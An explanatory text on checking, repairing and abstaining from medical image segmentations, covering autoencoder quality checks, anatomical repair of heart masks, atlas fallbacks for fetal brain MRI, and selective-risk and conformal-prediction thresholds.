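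Programs from different makers can share an error. Pape, Pfäffle and colleagues (2026), in *External Validation of Deeplasia for Automated Bone Age Assessment*, compared bone-age programs on X-rays of 1,653 children who had injured a hand. The programs overestimated the real age of adolescent girls by about 11 months. They all follow the same atlas, which shows American children from the 1930s and early 1940s, and girls now enter puberty earlier. This isn't a problem for a doctor who wants a bone age by the standards of that atlas, but it would mislead a court that wants to know a girl's real age. Asking a second program would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

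Developers can make shared errors less likely. Rassmann and colleagues trained nine networks and found that those trained in the same way gave more similar predictions, so they combined three trained in different ways. Measuring a different structure, or using a different kind of examination, should help more. For the imaginary kidney tool, a second volume calculated from the length, width and thickness of the same mask would add little, because most errors in the mask would affect both volumes. The kidney's length from a recent ultrasound depends on neither the mask nor the CT scan. It could reveal that the CT scan stopped inside the kidney, and perhaps that the CT scan belongs to another patient.

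## Learned shape models and fallback methods for rejected outputs

BoneXpert and the tube checker compare measurements that their developers chose by hand. For some structures, it is hard to say in advance what to measure. For example, nobody could describe the folds of the brain's surface in a short list of limits. A program can instead learn the usual shape of a structure from masks drawn by experts, then flag a new mask that does not fit this shape or change the mask until it does.

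Changing the mask is riskier. A check that rejects a mask warns somebody, but a bad repair produces a tidy mask and no warning.

### Rebuilding a mask from a short code

An autoencoder is a network made of an encoder, which reduces a mask to a short list of numbers called the code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the mask from the code. Developers train both on correct masks until the rebuilt masks match the originals. A mask of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 labels, while the code may have only 32 numbers, which can record how real organs differ from one another but not every possible stray region.

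The model should therefore rebuild a correct mask almost unchanged and make an impossible one look more like an organ. The difference between a mask and its rebuilt version is called the reconstruction error, and a program can flag masks for which this error is large. Like the hand-written rules, this check needs only the mask.

Whether the check flags a mask depends on how it measures the difference between the mask and the autoencoder's output. If the autoencoder removes a small stray region far from the kidney, a check based on Dice will probably let the mask pass, but one based on the Hausdorff distance should flag it.

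Correct masks with fine detail can also have a large reconstruction error. Billot, Magdamo and colleagues (2023), in *Robust machine learning segmentation for large-scale analysis of heterogeneous clinical brain MRI*, found that networks of this kind return very smooth masks, especially of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Their program, SynthSeg+, outlines brain structures on MRI scans of any type. One network makes a rough mask of four tissues, a second (the denoiser) corrects mistakes in that mask, and a third uses the corrected mask and the scan to draw the final mask.

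The simplest check they tried, which is related to reconstruction error, computes the Dice score between the denoiser's mask and the final mask. They tested it on 594 hospital scans. A neuroanatomist judged each final mask as a pass or a fail, and about 108 failed. The published percentages imply that the check missed 36 of these failures and wrongly rejected about 31 of the 486 good masks.

### Predicting the Dice score from the mask alone

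SynthSeg+ has a separate quality module that did much better. This network receives only the final mask and predicts the Dice score each of ten brain regions would get against an expert's mask. To train it, the developers degraded scans that had known correct masks, for example by adding noise and lowering the resolution. They then ran SynthSeg+ on these scans and computed the true Dice scores, so the module learned from SynthSeg+'s own errors. In the test, it rejected a scan if the predicted score of any region was below 0.65.

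On the same 594 scans, the module rejected almost no good masks and caught about 98 of the 108 failures, so about ten remained silent. A rival check, built around a variant of the autoencoder, caught the same share of failures but also rejected about nine good masks. (The published sensitivity of 99.9% is evidently the share of good masks that the module accepted. The share of failures it caught appears as the specificity, 90.6%.)

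Many of these failures were easy to catch. About 84 of the 108 came from 94 almost unusable scans that the researchers had added, such as scans showing the wrong organ or only part of the brain. Only about 24 came from the 500 ordinary scans. If all ten missed failures were among those 24, the module caught little more than half of the harder cases.

A separate score for each region lets a program discard one bad region and keep the rest. Billot and colleagues did this in a study of ageing with 14,752 scans, and kept between 88% and 91% of the volumes, depending on the region.

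### The same score for infants

SynthSeg+ was trained on adult brains. In *AI segmentation requires accounting for brain size to maintain performance*, Dorfschmidt, Mak and colleagues (2026) ran it on 26,716 scans of people from birth, or shortly before their due date, to the age of 35. None of the 1,493 scans of infants under three months passed the quality check.

Many of these rejections were probably correct. On a smaller set of scans with expert masks, from infants aged one to nine months, the true Dice scores were also lower for younger infants. A newborn's brain has about a quarter of the volume of an adult's, well outside the range in the training data.

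The researchers then changed the voxel size in each scan's header so that an infant's brain appeared as large as an adult's. In 57 scans with expert masks, this raised the Dice score of the worst region by 0.05 on average but did not raise the quality score. Cropping the enlarged scans closely around the head then raised the quality score by 0.12 and left the Dice score unchanged.

The quality score therefore depends partly on how much space surrounds the brain. Dorfschmidt and colleagues suggest that the module averages its predictions over the whole image, including areas outside the brain. A laboratory that only enlarged the scans would have thrown away good masks.

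With both changes, 91% of scans from children under two passed, up from 36%. This overstates the improvement in the masks, because cropping alone raises the score. A hospital that receives a new group of patients has to test both the masks and the quality score on them.

### Post-DAE and the missing lung

An autoencoder can also repair a faulty mask by rebuilding it. In *Post-DAE*, Larrazabal, Martínez and colleagues (2020) trained one for this purpose, called a denoising autoencoder because it learns to remove damage. They damaged experts' masks by adding and removing random shapes, growing or shrinking the outlines, and swapping labels near the edges, then trained the network to return the original from the damaged version.

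Post-DAE repairs a mask without using the scan. Its developers could therefore train it on masks from one collection of X-rays and use it on another, and a change of scanner affects it only through the masks it receives. Each repair takes 0.76 seconds on an ordinary processor.

The researchers tested it on chest X-rays and heart MRI scans, using masks of varying quality. The table shows results for masks from random forests, an older method that often leaves holes and stray regions.

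| Masks | Dice before repair | Dice after repair | Change in Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs, poor masks | 0.781 | 0.865 | −65% |
| Lungs and heart, good masks | 0.956 | 0.951 | −16% |
| Left ventricle of the heart, very poor masks | 0.46 | 0.47 | −15% |

The repair greatly improved the poor lung masks. It slightly lowered the Dice score of the good masks but removed some distant errors. The last row is the most worrying because the repaired ventricles are hardly more accurate than before but probably look more like ventricles. A doctor might therefore accept a mask they would have rejected before it was smoothed.

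Repairing a mask can also erase signs of disease from it. Larrazabal and colleagues tested Post-DAE on 38 X-rays of patients with tuberculosis, for which experts had drawn two sets of lung masks. One set covered only the air-filled part of the lung, and the other covered the whole lung, including areas hidden by fluid, which the experts estimated by mirroring the healthier side. Post-DAE moved the correct masks of the air-filled part significantly closer to the whole-lung masks. It had learned from X-rays without large abnormalities, so it filled in the missing part of the lung as it would an error in the mask.

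The repair would help a program that needs to know where to look for disease, but it would harm a patient whose doctor wanted to measure how much of the lung still holds air. In severe cases, the repair also failed to restore the whole lung, so the result matched neither set of masks.

### Moving an impossible heart to a possible one

Post-DAE can return a mask that still breaks a rule of anatomy, because nothing tests its output. *Cardiac Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees* (Painchaud, Skandarani and colleagues, 2020) combines a learned shape model with hand-written rules to prevent this.

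They wrote 16 rules for MRI slices across the heart. A mask breaks a rule if, for example, a ventricle has a hole in it, the heart muscle is in two pieces, or the left ventricle touches the right one. They set the limits on expert masks of both healthy and diseased hearts, so that no clinically relevant mask would fail. The program leaves a mask alone if it passes every rule. Otherwise it repairs the mask in three steps:

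1. An encoder turns the mask into a code z of 32 numbers.
2. The program searches a store of 4 million codes, all of which decode to valid hearts, for the code z′ nearest to z.
3. It moves from z towards z′ only as far as necessary to get a valid shape.

The new code in the third step is

z + α (z′ − z)

where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the code is z′, which is valid by construction, so the program always has an answer. To find a smaller α, it starts with 0.5 and decodes the result. If the heart is valid it tries 0.25, and if not it tries 0.75, and so on for five attempts. Suppose the heart is valid at 0.5, invalid at 0.25, valid at 0.375, invalid at 0.3125 and valid at 0.344. The program then uses 0.344, which changes the mask much less than replacing it with the stored heart.

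This works only if most codes between two valid hearts are valid too. In an ordinary autoencoder, 65% of the shapes between two expert masks broke a rule. The researchers switched to a variational autoencoder, which spreads its codes more evenly. They also aligned all the hearts and trained the model so that the code predicted the slice's position in the heart. With these changes, the share of shapes that broke a rule fell to 1.25%.

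The method needed the 4 million codes because the expert masks were too few to fill a 32-dimensional space. It generated random codes similar to those of the expert masks and kept the ones that decoded to valid hearts. Without these additions, the nearest valid heart was often quite different from the patient's. For one network, swapping in the nearest expert heart lowered the Dice score from 0.907 to 0.752, while the full method lowered it only to 0.903.

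Painchaud and colleagues tested the method on the outputs of 11 segmentation programs for 1,076 MRI slices. Before the repair, between 55 and 572 slices per program broke at least one rule, and afterward none did. One program had learned about heart shapes during training and still produced 139 invalid slices. The table shows three of the networks. The ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out in one beat, and doctors use it to diagnose heart failure.

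| Network | Invalid slices before repair | Dice | Hausdorff distance (mm) | Error in ejection fraction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 128 | 0.926 → 0.923 | 9.1 → 9.2 | 2.2 → 2.2 |
| Middling | 324 | 0.907 → 0.903 | 10.8 → 11.0 | 2.8 → 2.8 |
| Least accurate | 572 | 0.800 → 0.752 | 27.5 → 10.2 | 6.2 → 9.1 |

For the better networks, the repair made the heart shapes valid with almost no loss of accuracy. Painchaud and colleagues write that it does not worsen the overall scores of inaccurate methods either, but the results in the last row contradict this. The Hausdorff distance improved greatly there, but the Dice score fell and the error in the ejection fraction grew by almost half.

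They also tested 2,000 ultrasound images with seven programs. The repair removed every invalid shape for six programs and left two for the seventh. In one of these images, the original mask was so bad that the program misjudged which way the heart was pointing, and the repaired mask lay at right angles to the real heart.

### What a repair can hide

Before the repair, 572 slices from the least accurate network broke a rule, so a simple check would have flagged more than half of its output. The repair hid these errors from the check, which would then have flagged nothing even though the ejection fractions were worse.

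Painchaud and colleagues argue that doctors are better off with a system that produces plausible masks close to the right ones than with one that sometimes produces absurd shapes, because absurd shapes make them distrust even correct measurements. This is reasonable when the mask needs only a small correction. But when the network has missed the heart altogether, doctors should distrust the mask, and an absurd shape is useful evidence that the network has failed.

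A system that repairs masks should therefore run its checks on the original mask and keep that mask. It should also report how much the repair changed the measurement. If filling a small hole changes a kidney's volume from 158 to 160 ml, the doctor can probably ignore it. If a repair changes the volume from 120 to 160 ml, a radiologist should look at the scan, because the kidney may really have an unusual shape.

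Some newer networks avoid impossible shapes without a repair step. *Mask-HybridGNet* (Gaggion, Ledesma-Carbayo and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that outputs each organ's outline as a fixed ring of points, each connected to exactly two neighbours, so the organ can't break into pieces. But this means a connectedness check can't catch the network's errors, because an outline in the wrong place is still in one piece.

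The underlying weakness of Post-DAE and the heart method is that they repair the mask without using the scan again. SynthSeg+ avoids this by giving both the scan and the denoiser's corrected mask to the network that draws the final mask. In tests on 500 hospital scans, its Dice scores were 3.1 to 6.2 points (out of 100) higher than with a denoiser as the last step.

### An atlas as a second opinion

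A fallback outlines the organ by a different method, often using an atlas, which is a reference scan with a label for every structure. Registration stretches the atlas to fit the patient's scan, and the labels move with it. Because the stretching is smooth, neighbouring structures stay neighbours, and the result rarely contains a piece of an organ far from its proper place. However, the edges are usually less precise than a good network's.

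The atlas can also be used to check the network's output. *Automated Segmentation of Fetal Intracranial Volume in Three‐Dimensional Ultrasound Using Deep Learning* describes such a check for masks of the inside of the fetal skull. The program computes the Dice score between the network's mask and the mask from a registered template. An expert who did not know these scores rated 2,040 of the network's masks. Almost all masks with a score of at least 0.90 were acceptable, but only about 67% of those between 0.85 and 0.90 were.

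*A Dempster-Shafer approach to trustworthy AI with application to fetal brain MRI* (Fidon, Aertsen and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that switches between a network and an atlas separately for each voxel. The paper compares the system to a traffic light controller that changes all the lights to a flashing warning if it detects green in conflicting directions.

The main network is nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation program, trained to label eight tissues in the fetal brain. The fallback aligns several atlases of about the right gestational age with the scan and averages their labels, giving more weight to the atlases that match best. A set of rules then determines which labels are possible at each voxel.

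The anatomical rules also come from the atlases, but in a looser form. For each tissue, the program enlarges the atlas mask by a safety margin, much as radiotherapists add a margin around a tumour. The rule forbids that tissue outside the enlarged mask and has no effect inside it. For example, the cerebellum lies at the lower back of the brain, so its rule forbids labelling voxels at the front as cerebellum but does not require any particular voxel to have that label.

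The researchers set each margin from training scans with expert masks. They measured how far the atlas mask had to grow to cover nearly all of the true structure and chose a distance that was enough in 95% of the scans. In the remaining 5%, the rule can forbid a correct label.

### Belief in sets of classes

"Not cerebellum" is awkward to express as a probability, because it does not say how likely each of the other tissues is. Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability, solves this by assigning belief to sets of classes. Let C be the set of all classes. A belief assignment m gives every subset A of C a number between 0 and 1, such that

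m(∅) = 0 and Σ m(A) = 1

where ∅ is the empty set and the sum runs over all subsets. The number m(A) is the belief that the true class is somewhere in A, with no opinion about which member of A it is.

Suppose a voxel has three possible classes: cerebellum, white matter and fluid. The statement "this is not cerebellum" is written as m({white matter, fluid}) = 1, and complete ignorance as m(C) = 1. Complete ignorance differs from giving each class a probability of one third, which would be a definite claim that all three are equally likely. Ordinary probabilities are the special case in which all the belief goes to sets with a single member.

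Dempster's rule combines two independent sources, m₁ and m₂. For any non-empty set A,

(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(A) = Σ m₁(E) m₂(F) / (1 − K)

The sum runs over all pairs of sets E and F whose overlap is exactly A. K, the conflict, is the same sum over all pairs that do not overlap. Dividing by 1 − K discards the contradictions and makes the remaining beliefs add up to 1. If K is 1, the sources contradict each other completely and the rule is undefined.

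The complete system for one voxel is

p_final = ((1 − ε) p_network + ε p_fallback) ⊕ m_anatomy ⊕ m_intensity

Here p_network and p_fallback are the class probabilities from the two methods, and ε is a small positive weight. The term m_anatomy combines the rules for all the tissues. Because fluid is bright on this type of MRI, the term m_intensity raises the probabilities of fluid and background relative to the other classes at bright voxels, without ruling out any class.

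The anatomical rules have a simple effect. Let p be the mixture of the two methods' probabilities, and let S be the set of classes that the rules allow at this voxel, so that m_anatomy(S) = 1. Each probability p(c) belongs to the single-member set {c}. If c is in S, the overlap of {c} and S is {c}, so p(c) goes into the numerator unchanged. If c is not in S, the two sets do not overlap, and p(c) counts as conflict. The denominator is then 1 minus the total probability of the forbidden classes, which equals the total for the allowed ones:

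p′(c) = p(c) / Σ p(s) if c is in S

p′(c) = 0 if c is not in S

where the sum runs over all classes s in S. In other words, the program sets the forbidden classes to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

The rules can't forbid every class at a voxel, because each voxel lies inside the atlas mask of at least one class. The fallback gives that class some probability. When ε is above zero, the mixture therefore never contradicts the rules completely, and the system always produces an answer.

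### When the fallback takes over

Suppose the rules forbid cerebellum at a voxel. The fallback gives white matter a probability of 0.7 and fluid 0.3, and its weight ε is 0.001. The table shows the results for two network outputs.

| | Cerebellum | White matter | Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network is certain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture | 0.999 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 |
| Result | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Network is almost certain | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
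| Mixture | 0.97902 | 0.01069 | 0.01029 |
| Result | 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

In the first case, removing the forbidden class removes all of the network's probability, so the fallback's small contribution alone determines the result after rescaling. In the second case, the network leaves 0.01 on each of the other classes. This is far more than the fallback contributes, so the result is close to an even split, although the fallback clearly favours white matter.

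If r is the probability that the network leaves on the allowed classes, the fallback's share of the result is

ε / (ε + (1 − ε) r)

With ε = 0.001, this share is about 5% when r is 0.02, 50% when r is 0.001, and 91% when r is 0.0001. The fallback therefore takes over only when the network is extremely confident in a forbidden class. When the network is wrong but slightly less sure, the system mostly relies on the network's second guess. Fidon and colleagues prove that the system switches completely to the fallback when the network gives every allowed class zero probability, but a softmax rarely outputs exactly zero, so many voxels will get a mix of the two methods.

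A developer could avoid this by using only the fallback wherever the network assigns more than half its probability to forbidden classes. That would be a different system, so its accuracy would need to be tested separately.

### Results on fetal brain scans

Fidon and colleagues collected 540 fetal brain scans from 13 sources, with gestational ages from 19 to 40 weeks. Three of the sources are published atlases, whose scans are averages over many fetuses. They trained nnU-Net on the atlases and on 172 scans from a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, and tested the system on the rest. (The paper gives 349 test scans, but its own counts leave 321.)

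The training scans showed normal brains and brains affected by spina bifida, a defect of the spine that often displaces the cerebellum. Atlases exist for both groups. A third group had other diseases, such as bleeding in the brain, that had no atlas and did not appear in the training scans. The table gives the average Dice score (out of 100) and then the average 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance in millimetres.

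| Test group | Scans | nnU-Net alone | Fallback alone | Simple average | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, Leuven | 48 | 90.4 / 2.0 | 85.7 / 1.5 | 90.9 / 1.6 | 91.1 / 1.2 |
| Normal, new centres | 63 | 86.6 / 1.9 | 84.1 / 1.5 | 87.7 / 1.5 | 87.4 / 1.3 |
| Spina bifida, Leuven | 71 | 80.6 / 3.5 | 78.8 / 2.3 | 81.6 / 3.1 | 82.2 / 2.3 |
| Spina bifida, new centres | 86 | 75.2 / 4.5 | 76.2 / 2.8 | 77.9 / 3.4 | 78.0 / 2.8 |
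| Other diseases, Leuven | 35 | 83.6 / 3.5 | 78.6 / 3.7 | 83.5 / 3.4 | 83.3 / 3.2 |
| Other diseases, new centres | 18 | 82.7 / 3.3 | 82.5 / 2.4 | 84.6 / 2.5 | 84.2 / 2.0 |

The system helped most where both the scanner and the anatomy were difficult. For spina bifida at new centres, the Dice score rose from 75.2 to 78.0 and the distance fell from 4.5 to 2.8 mm. The fallback alone had the same distance and a higher Dice score than nnU-Net in this group, so the atlas was more robust there. For normal brains at Leuven, the fallback scored nearly five Dice points lower than the network, which is a reason not to use it for every voxel.

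For other diseases at Leuven, the Dice score fell from 83.6 to 83.3. The drop is small, but it occurred in the group with the most severe abnormalities, where an atlas of other brains is least likely to fit. The better results for other diseases at new centres come from only 18 scans with milder disease.

Simple averaging gives the network and the fallback equal weight and uses no rules. Its Dice scores were about as good as the full system's, but its distances were significantly larger in every group. The example voxel shows a likely reason. If the network gives cerebellum a probability of 1, the average is 0.5 for cerebellum, 0.35 for white matter and 0.15 for fluid. Cerebellum still has the highest probability, so the misplaced piece stays in the mask.

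Applying the rules to this average gave results of 78.6 and 2.7 mm for spina bifida at new centres, slightly better than the full system with nnU-Net. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the anatomical rules rather than the exact way the two methods are mixed. The intensity rule made almost no difference to nnU-Net. A weaker network, SwinUNETR, gained more from the two kinds of rule together, and its Dice score for spina bifida at new centres rose from 65.2 to 71.6.

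Eight experts also rated the masks for 50 scans from new centres, scoring each mask from 0 to 5 without knowing which method had produced it. The full system's average score was lower than nnU-Net's for seven scans, by at most 0.32 points. It was higher by more than 0.32 points for 33 scans, and by more than one point for seven of these. The ratings matter because the 95th-percentile distance can miss small stray regions that an expert would notice.

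### Where the atlases stop

The rules can only be as accurate as the atlases they are based on. In many fetuses with spina bifida before 27 weeks, the fluid around the brain shrinks to a few separate pockets. Smooth stretching cannot split one region into several, so the rule for this fluid does not hold for these patients. The atlases also begin at 21 weeks, and the system's accuracy declined for younger fetuses.

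Several fetuses in the study had no corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that connects the two halves of the brain. An atlas of normal brains contains one, so the fallback alone would tend to label one in these fetuses too. In the full system, the rule only limits where a corpus callosum may be, so the network can still leave it out. This is a good reason to write rules that forbid labels instead of requiring them.

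The system also needs the diagnosis as an input, because it uses different atlases and margins for normal brains and for spina bifida. For fetuses with spina bifida, the fallback's Dice score fell from 77.6 to 75.4 on the tuning scans when the researchers used all the atlases. If nobody has noticed the condition, the system will use the wrong atlases.

An alternative is to train the network on more kinds of scan. Fidon and colleagues estimate that ten scans for every combination of 20 gestational weeks, ten conditions and five hospitals would already come to 10,000, and experts would have to outline every one. There may never be enough patients with rare diseases. The fallback needs no extra training of the network, but it added an average of 14 minutes to the four that nnU-Net takes. The researchers expect running the registrations in parallel to remove most of this delay.

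Replacing voxels can hide a failure, just as repairing a shape can. If the rules discard half of the network's cerebellum, the final mask may look normal even though something was clearly wrong with the scan or the network. Fidon and colleagues propose reporting such a case as an incident, even when the fallback handled it correctly. The program already computes the conflict K for every voxel, so it could show the doctor where the rules overrode the network.

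The imaginary kidney tool could fall back on an atlas when its network's mask spills into the spleen. But if a surgeon has removed one kidney, an atlas with two kidneys will place a mask where the missing one was, and that mask will pass the anatomical checks because a kidney normally sits there. A fallback also can't help with a scan that stops inside a kidney, since no method can outline tissue that the scanner did not record. In both cases the tool should withhold the volume.

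## Deciding when the system should abstain

Most cases are less clear than a scan that stops inside a kidney. A mask may have a slightly low confidence score, or break a rule that correct masks sometimes break too. Somebody then has to decide how much doubt justifies withholding the result and sending the case to a person.

### Coverage and selective risk

A system that abstains more often usually makes fewer mistakes, but it also helps with fewer cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe this trade-off with two numbers:

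coverage = cases answered / all cases

selective risk = wrong answers / cases answered

The table ranks ten invented cases by confidence. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the system answers that case and all the cases above it.

| Case | Confidence | Output | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.96 | Right | 30% | 0% |
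| 4 | 0.95 | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.91 | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.88 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.84 | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.73 | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.66 | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.58 | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk, in the last column, against coverage, in the column before it. Here the risk stays at zero up to 30% coverage, jumps to 25% because of the confident error in case 4, falls to 14%, and then rises to 30% at full coverage. The end point is the same for any confidence score, because selective risk at full coverage is the network's error rate. An ideal score would rank the three errors last, so its curve would stay at zero up to 70% coverage.

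Selective risk is the right measure for a doctor deciding how far to trust an answer on the screen. For judging a whole system, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, prefer the generalized risk, which is the number of silent failures divided by all cases. In the example, the generalized risk stays at 10% as coverage rises from 40% to 70%, because the system accepts the same single error throughout. The selective risk falls only because the system accepts more correct answers.

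Traub and colleagues also argue that the AURC, the average selective risk that researchers use to compare confidence scores, gives confident errors too much weight. With ten cases, an error on the most confident case adds 29 times as much to the AURC as an error on the least confident case, but only ten times as much to the average generalized risk. Switching to the generalized risk changed the ranking of confidence scores on five of six datasets.

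### Chow's rule

The curve shows what is possible, but choosing a point on it requires a view of how bad an error is. Let p be the probability that an output is right, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a human review. Answering costs (1 − p) × E on average, and abstaining costs R. The system should therefore answer only if

(1 − p) × E ≤ R, which means p ≥ 1 − R / E

Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper, sets the minimum probability of being correct at which the system should answer. If an error is as bad as 20 reviews, that minimum is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95.

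One kind of error is often worse than another. Suppose missing a tumour is as bad as having a person review 100 cases, and a false alarm is as bad as five reviews. The system should then report "no tumour" only if the probability of a tumour is at most 1%, and "tumour" only if it is at least 80%. It should send all other cases to a person for review.

The basic rule also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers get 3% of the doubtful cases wrong, abstaining costs 1 + 0.03 × 20 = 1.6 reviews, and the threshold falls to 0.92. In some cases, a review doesn't help. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes inputs that are unlike the training data from inputs that are ambiguous, for example because they lack the necessary information. A radiologist can probably read a scan from a new machine, but can't measure a kidney that is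 only partly in the picture, so that patient needs another scan.

The rule can fail when the probabilities are wrong. If a network gives outputs from a new scanner a probability of 0.96 but only 80% of them are right, the rule accepts them all. The expected loss per output is then 0.2 × 20 = 4 reviews, compared with 1 for asking a person. The probabilities need not be exact, though, because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold p lies, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains. An output with a true probability of 0.99 and a stated one of 0.96 is still rightly accepted. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) is therefore a little too pessimistic in saying that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

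A hospital can use its own cases to check whether the system's confidence scores match its accuracy. If 160 of 200 outputs with scores near 0.96 are correct, the hospital should treat a score of 0.96 as an 80% chance of being correct.

### Ten thousand scans

Suppose a clinic runs 10,000 scans through a network that fails on 200 of them. The clinic's check catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 correct outputs. With a stricter limit, the check would catch 90% of the failures but wrongly flag 15% of the correct outputs.

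| | First limit | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 160 | 180 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 490 | 1,470 |
| Cases sent to review | 650 | 1,650 |
| Cases answered | 9,350 | 8,350 |
| Silent failures | 40 | 20 |
| Coverage | 93.5% | 83.5% |
| Selective risk | 0.43% | 0.24% |

The stricter limit halves the silent failures but requires 1,000 more reviews, or 50 for each of the 20 additional failures caught. If a silent failure counts as much as 20 reviews, the first limit is better, with a total of 650 + 40 × 20 = 1,450 reviews, compared with 1,650 + 20 × 20 = 2,050 for the stricter limit and 4,000 without any check. The stricter limit is better only if a silent failure counts for more than 50 reviews, as it may when the result decides whether a patient has surgery.

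The calculation assumes that staff have time for the reviews. At five minutes each, 650 reviews take 54 hours and 1,650 take 138. If the clinic can't spare that time, reviewers will probably hurry, and any errors they miss will become failures again.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that gave a selective risk of 1% in a test may have done so by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method for choosing the threshold limits the role of luck. It needs calibration images, which are labelled images not used in training.

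1. Rank the calibration images by confidence and try a threshold.
2. Count the m images above it and the k errors among them.
3. Find the highest error rate b that could plausibly have produced so few errors.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold, which gives more coverage. Otherwise try a higher one.

The third step solves this equation for b:

Σ C(m, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ

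The sum runs over j from 0 to k, and C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j images from m. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. The user sets δ, the accepted chance that the guarantee is false, and the method divides δ by the number of thresholds tested.

If there are no errors, the equation simplifies to (1 − b)^m = δ. To guarantee a selective risk below 1% with 95% certainty at a single threshold, a developer needs 299 accepted images without an error. If the method tries ten thresholds, the number rises to 528. Targets close to the true error rate require many more images. The clinic above, with a selective risk of 0.43%, would need more than 20,000 accepted scans with known answers to guarantee that the risk is below 0.5%.

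Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with about 5,000 calibration images and a δ of 0.001. Without abstaining, the network got 6.5% of images wrong. With a target error rate of 1%, the system answered 78.6% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one, with the set made large enough to guarantee that it contains the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.

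For each of n calibration images, the developer computes an error score, such as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the right class. With n = 99, the limit q is the 90th smallest of these scores. For a new image, the set contains every class whose score, computed in the same way, is at most q. If q is 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3. An image with probabilities of 0.9 for "benign" and 0.1 for "malignant" gets the set {benign}, and the system can answer. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the set contains both classes, and the system should abstain.

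This works because, if the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, no matter how inaccurate the network's probabilities are.

The guarantee limits the error rate across all sets, though, not the error rate among the single answers a doctor will see. Suppose the system returns both classes for 300 of 1,000 images and one class for the other 700. A set with both classes always contains the right one, so all the errors are among the single answers. If 10% of all sets are wrong, then 100 of the 700 single answers are wrong, or about 14%. A hospital that wants at most 10% errors among these answers has to limit that rate, called the selective risk, directly.

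For a measurement, the same method gives a range, such as 160 ml plus or minus 12 ml. In the simplest version, the range is equally wide for every patient, so its width can't help the system decide which cases to abstain on. To make the range wider for harder cases, the developer has to scale the errors by an estimate of each case's difficulty, such as how much several networks disagree.

### Why the guarantees lapse

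Both guarantees assume that new images come from the same source as the calibration images. After a change of scanner, the error scores may be higher, and the set may then contain the right class for 70% of patients instead of 90%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's threshold can fail in the same way, and neither method gives a warning.

A fixed threshold can stop working well when the data change. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) set the recall threshold for Google's mammography AI on data from 2016, then ran the system at two London screening services in 2023 without letting it affect care. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The system still ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both the old and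 the new data, but the old threshold didn't suit the new data. After about two weeks the researchers reset it, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

This threshold separated "recall" from "normal" rather than answers from abstentions, but a confidence threshold depends on the old data in the same way. A guarantee therefore holds only for a particular network, scanner and group of patients. When one of these changes, the hospital has to re-establish the guarantee with new labelled cases. Until it does, a check for unfamiliar images is the better protection.

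### Combining a score with a broken rule

Some rules, such as the one against kidney masks that touch the last slice, apply no matter how confident the network is. When an output breaks one of the other rules, the system should revise the probability that the output is right, and can then apply Chow's rule to the new probability.

Among 10,000 masks whose confidence score corresponds to a 98% chance of being right, we would expect 200 to be wrong. If 40% of the wrong masks and 2% of the correct ones break a certain rule, then 80 wrong masks and 196 correct ones break it. A mask that breaks the rule therefore has only a 71% chance of being right. This is well below the 95% threshold, so the system should abstain.

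A weaker rule, which 20% of wrong masks and 10% of correct ones break, would flag 40 wrong masks and 980 correct ones. A flagged mask would still have a 96% chance of being correct, so the system should answer. But if the confidence score had implied a 96% chance before the check, breaking the same rule would have lowered it to 92%, and the system should abstain. A weak rule should change the decision only in cases that are already doubtful.

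The percentages of masks that break a rule have to be calculated from masks with similar confidence scores. If most confident errors are normally shaped masks in slightly the wrong place, they will break fewer rules than other errors. A calculation based on all errors will then overestimate the chance that a confident mask is wrong when it breaks a rule.

*Improving the Reliability of Medical Diagnostic Models through Rule-Based Decision Deferral*, by Bereska, Marquering and colleagues, uses rules alone to decide when to abstain. Their program, VasQNet, outlines pancreatic tumours and nearby blood vessels on CT and decides whether a surgeon could remove the tumour. The extended version abstains if the outlines break rules about the vessels' anatomy or the tumour's position and size. Agreement with a radiologist rose from 67% to 90%.

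Of the 31 decisions the program withheld, 17 would have been wrong and 14 right. These figures fit a total of 60 scans, which would mean that the program answered only 29 and got three of those wrong. The rules worked better than chance, since withholding 31 scans at random would have caught about ten errors. But a surgeon would have had to do without the program for about half the patients.

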